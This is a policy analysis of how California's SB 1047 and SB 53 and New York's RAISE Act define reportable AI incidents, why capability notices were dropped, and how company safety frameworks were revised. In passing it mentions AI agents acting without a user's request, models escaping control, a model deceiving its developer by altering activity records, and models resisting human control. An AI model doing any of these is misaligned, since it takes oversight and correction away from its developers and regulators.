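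METR has tried something close to this. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the assessment covered a fixed month, 16 February to 16 March. Except where the report noted otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Companies can evidently work to a common schedule, but these four volunteered, and a company with something to hide might not have.

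Whether periodic reports succeed depends on what companies must put in them. California's summaries need to cover only the assessments a company has made. Under a stricter rule, a company would have to list every model above a certain size, the tests it ran on each, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the result, and write "not tested" where it had run no test. A dishonest company could still claim ten attempts after making one, but that would be a false statement to the government, and an inspector could disprove it from the company's computer records. Today, a company that skips a test may not have to tell anyone.

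## Why laws name events and company frameworks name capabilities

No American state requires a capability notice, although developers have built their own policies around capabilities. The difference is smaller than it first looks.

### How far the contrast holds

The three state laws share a definition because California's legislators chose it in September 2025 and the other two states later copied it. Other policymakers chose differently. The EU requires notice when training passes a compute threshold, President Biden's 2023 order required developers to hand over test results, and Moran's House bill would directly require capability notices.

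California's law also requires a large developer's framework to define thresholds for dangerous capabilities and explain how the company checks for them. Companies rarely mention capabilities when they promise to inform a government.

In practice, then, a model's capabilities mostly determine what a company does with it, while events determine what the company must tell the state. This doesn't explain why California required developers to set capability thresholds but not to report when a model crossed one. For several weeks in the summer of 2025, its bill would have required those reports.

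### The incident rule in SB 1047

Scott Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. An analysis for the California State Assembly described these models as so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist". Most of the duties came before release. Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which roughly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

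The bill's reporting rule covered events, but not only harmful ones. Under its final text, a developer had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". The incident had to be one of four kinds:

- a model acting on its own, without a user's request;
- theft, escape or unauthorized access involving the weights;
- a critical failure of the developer's controls;
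- unauthorized use of the model to cause or enable critical harm.

If the developer had noticed the theft of Tern's weights on 10 April, it would have had until 13 April to report it, even though the thief had hurt nobody. The rule also gives some support to Wiener's claim that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. The agents acted without a user's request and the controls failed, though OpenAI could have disputed whether this demonstrably raised the risk of a catastrophe.

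A test result alone was not on the list. The bill needed a capability notice less than later bills did, because it would have let the attorney general request unredacted safety records and barred developers from releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest models, ignored how people would use them, and lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He did not object to the reporting rule. He then appointed a working group, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley, to propose a more evidence-based approach.

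### The capability trigger of July 2025

In June 2025 the working group recommended "adverse event" reporting, a term from medicine, with compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. Wiener's new bill, SB 53, had dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster until 8 July, when he added safety protocols and four categories of critical safety incident. These categories were much broader than those in force today.

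A week later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection went further. Its analysis for the 16 July hearing, *SB 53* (2025), argues that the bill would reveal how companies tested their models but not enough about what the models could do. It cites two documents that the working group had quoted, in which Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks and OpenAI reported that some of its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. The committee also thought thresholds would make companies more accountable, since outside experts could test models against them.

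Wiener accepted the committee's amendments. Developers would have to state their thresholds and publish whether a new model had reached one. They would also have to report a fifth kind of critical safety incident, attaining a "dangerous capability or catastrophic risk threshold" for the first time, to the attorney general within 15 days. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the committee approved the bill 9 to 0 despite renewed objections from technology companies.

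The fifth category was in effect a capability notice. It would have required Tern's developer, whose model crossed its cyberattack threshold on 10 March, to report by 25 March, 87 days before the blackout.

The trigger had weaknesses. It was unclear whether "for the first time" referred to each model or to the company. If it referred to the company, a developer's next dangerous model would need no report. "Attaining" also seems to require a finding that the model has reached the threshold, so the deadline for Astra could have been 16 September 2026, 15 days after OpenAI told the public that the model was Critical.

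### From "capacity" to "doing"

The Assembly amended SB 53 on 2 September and again on 5 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The summaries of successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that legislators first removed the requirement for outside audits. The next rewrite, which no longer contained the capability trigger, had reports go to the Office of Emergency Services instead of the attorney general.

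The decisive change was in the definitions. The July version had defined a dangerous capability as "the capacity of a foundation model" to do things such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. The September version moved that list into the definition of catastrophic risk, which now referred to a single incident involving a model "doing" them. Legislators also limited the weights category to thefts that lead to death or injury, removed property damage from the loss-of-control category, and counted deception only if it demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

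These cuts mattered in July 2026. Under the earlier wording, a loss of control was reportable if it caused any damage to property, however small, including intangible property. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach by 4 August. The deception category might also have applied, because the company would not have had to judge how far the altered activity records raised the risk of a catastrophe.

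The September version was broader in one respect, because its reporting duty covers any frontier developer, whereas the July duties applied only to developers with revenues above $100 million a year. The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 7, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

### New York's original text

New York's legislature had meanwhile passed the RAISE Act, whose incident rule closely resembled SB 1047's. It made events such as the theft of model weights or a model acting without a user's request reportable if they provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A spokesperson for the act's sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, told the news outlet San Francisco Public Press that this "could also include events that haven't yet led to harm". Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from technology, thought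 New York had closed the gap California left on stolen weights.

The 2026 amendment replaced that wording with California's four categories, so a company in New York will not have to report a theft of weights that has hurt nobody.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, enacted | RAISE Act, as first passed | RAISE Act, amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model crosses the developer's capability threshold | No report | Report, the first time | No report | No report | No report |
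| Weights stolen, nobody hurt | Report if risk of critical harm demonstrably rises | Report | No report | Report if there is demonstrable evidence of increased risk | No report |
| Model escapes control, nobody hurt | Same condition as for theft | Report if it damages property or deceives the developer | Report only for deception that materially raises catastrophic risk | Same condition as for theft | Same as enacted SB 53 |
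| Ordinary deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

Only one of the five versions had a capability trigger, but three would have required reports of dangerous events that hurt nobody. Two changes therefore need explaining. The drafters dropped the capability trigger, and they moved from requiring reports on evidence of risk to requiring them on evidence of harm.

### Explanations for the laws

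Industry bargaining is the explanation with the most direct support in the record. A second analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, for a hearing on 11 September 2025, says the narrowing was meant "to address opposition concerns". In July, the California Chamber of Commerce and allied trade groups had asked legislators to "eliminate vague triggers". They had also said that catastrophic risk, critical safety incident and dangerous capability overlapped, and had asked for simpler terms. The September version merged two of the three terms.

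The record does not show who wanted the capability trigger removed. The trade groups' July letter addressed a draft that did not yet contain it, and their September letter came after it had been removed. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Wiener talked with TechNet, a trade group. When the newspaper asked who had made particular edits, a spokesperson replied that the office was "unable to answer these questions".

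The governor's office may have pressed for the change as hard as any company did. In CalMatters' hearing transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, attributes the last amendments to negotiations with the administration and other interested parties. The governor had already vetoed one bill and could credibly threaten to veto another.

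The trigger was probably dropped deliberately, though no public document gives the reason. It could also have been lost in redrafting, because it relied on the term "dangerous capability", which the new text no longer defined. But the law still requires large developers to set thresholds, and a drafter could have kept the trigger by referring to those.

Anthropic's letter of support suggests a subtler form of influence, in which companies' existing practices shaped the bill. Anthropic welcomed the September bill as formalizing practices that it and many other developers already followed, and the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* states that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". No company had firmly promised to notify a government about capabilities, so a bill built from existing promises would leave that out. But compulsory incident reports to a state agency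 were not an established practice either, and they stayed in the bill.

Laws may also name events because events are easier to define and penalize. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, objected to liability based on "what a model might enable rather than what it has demonstrably done". A court can count casualties more easily than it can decide what a model could do in skilled hands. This is a good reason for the mass-harm category, even if the casualty threshold is arbitrary. "We had to pick a number," Wiener's communications director said of the threshold.

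This reason is weaker for the other categories. The enacted law leaves "loss of control" undefined, and its deception category depends on a judgement about risk that is as uncertain as any capability test. The July trigger was in some ways simpler. The state would have had to prove that a company's staff had concluded a model crossed the company's own threshold, and that the company had not reported it. A company could escape the duty by avoiding that conclusion or by setting the threshold very high. That risk of evasion is a serious flaw, but the trade groups complained about vagueness.

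Other industries offered a model. The working group wrote that government monitoring elsewhere brings in reports of "medical complications, equipment malfunctions, near misses, and other unforeseen hazards". Legislators who followed that advice would naturally think in terms of events, but the enacted definition departs from it by leaving out most near misses.

Other industries also have reporting duties that don't depend on an injury. In the United States, a car maker has five working days to notify the road safety regulator after determining that a vehicle has a safety defect. A manufacturer or seller of consumer products must report within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. These rules are the closest established equivalents to a capability notice because they concern what a product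 could do. The comparison is imperfect because a faulty brake helps no one, whereas the ability to find software flaws also helps defenders. Still, legislators could have found a precedent for either incident reports or capability notices.

States might also have avoided capability notices because they lack national-security expertise. A finding about nerve agents or attacks on power networks is more useful to a federal agency with classified knowledge than to a state emergency office. The trade groups warned in September that Cal OES would need strong protection against criminals and foreign adversaries if it held companies' risk summaries.

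The drafting record mostly counts against this explanation. Newsom's veto message disagreed with people who thought California had no role in the national-security implications of AI. Legislators then arranged for Cal OES to receive quarterly confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, which may contain the same sensitive findings as a capability notice. It is therefore unlikely that they refused the office a notice within 15 days because it lacked expertise. The office's lack of expertise is a better argument for sending notices elsewhere than for not requiring them.

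New York adopted California's definition because it wanted the two laws to match. Governor Kathy Hochul publicly said that New York's act builds on California's framework and creates a common benchmark for leading technology states. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, suggested that aligned laws in two large states might better withstand federal attempts to override them. It is only an inference that Hochul also adopted the definition for that reason.

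The match is incomplete, since New York kept its shorter deadline. A wish for uniformity also cannot explain why California chose its definition, because it had no other state law to match at the time. If California had kept the July text, New York and Illinois might have adopted a capability trigger for the sake of uniformity.

### If-then promises and the Seoul commitments

Company frameworks instead began in September 2023, when the evaluators who later became METR proposed "responsible scaling policies". Anthropic published the first one that month. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky called the general form an if-then commitment. If a model gains a certain ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay the model's release or development until they are.

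This form needs a trigger that comes before harm. A company deciding whether to release a model has no record of outside use, and if Tern's developer had waited for a blackout before adding filters, the filters would have come too late for the first victims. A state legislature writing a reporting rule can wait for events, although waiting gives it less warning. This difference in purpose is the best explanation for why the frameworks name capabilities, and it doesn't require guessing at anyone's motives.

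Governments endorsed the approach at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds, and to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

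Under the Seoul text, a company could base a threshold on capabilities, estimated risk, its safeguards, or the setting in which people would use the model, and most companies chose capabilities.

Telling governments was a minor part of the agreement. The companies committed to share with trusted actors, including their home governments, details they could not publish. They would do so "as appropriate", with no set trigger or deadline.

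Developers' access to their models explains why they could write capability thresholds before anyone else, but not why states declined to ask for test results. Developers have the model first, know its training, and can switch off its safeguards, so they can write a threshold that a legislator would struggle to draft. They hold the test results, but they also hold the usage logs, and legislators demanded incident reports based on those. Biden's order showed that a government could demand test results too.

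### Promises that companies can reword

A company that writes and interprets its own promise can use a vaguer trigger than a legislature can. If "significantly assist" turns out to cover too much, the company can clarify it next month, while a legislature would have to vote again. The company also does not risk a fine for misreading the phrase in the meantime.

Two leading developers used that freedom to weaken commitments in 2025 and 2026:

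- **OpenAI, April 2025.** The second version of its Preparedness Framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI said that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of dangerous ability.
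- **Anthropic, May 2025.** Shortly before it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules, it narrowed those rules so that they no longer covered sophisticated insiders.
- **Anthropic, February 2026.** Its 2023 policy had promised to pause development if its models outran its safety measures. The third version no longer bound the company to do so regardless of what competitors did.

Other companies published late. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished framework. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published the model card only weeks later, and British legislators complained that the company had broken its Seoul promises. These delays didn't change the commitments themselves, but outsiders had to wait for information they had been led to expect.

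Both OpenAI and Anthropic gave competition as a reason for their larger changes. We can only infer whether they feared losing customers or sincerely believed that a careful developer's pause would leave the field to careless ones. Not every revision weakened a framework. Anthropic's 2026 version added regular Risk Reports and outside review, and Google DeepMind extended its framework in 2025 to cover models that might resist human control.

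Since January 2026 these promises have carried some legal weight, because California can penalize a large developer for breaking its own framework. The developer can still reword a promise fairly easily, since it only has to publish material changes, with a justification, within 30 days. The document OpenAI designates for California's law does not include its promise to halt development. This omission limits the company's legal exposure, whether or not OpenAI intended that.

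The July 2025 trigger would have had the same weakness, because it relied on thresholds that the developer wrote. If Tern's developer had changed its threshold in February from taking over a power network to taking over one with active defenders, the attorney general would have received no report. Tern would not have crossed the new threshold in the 10 March test, which used an undefended mock-up. A legislature can prevent this by writing the thresholds into the law, as H.R. 9477 would partly do, but then it has to define dangerous capabilities itself.
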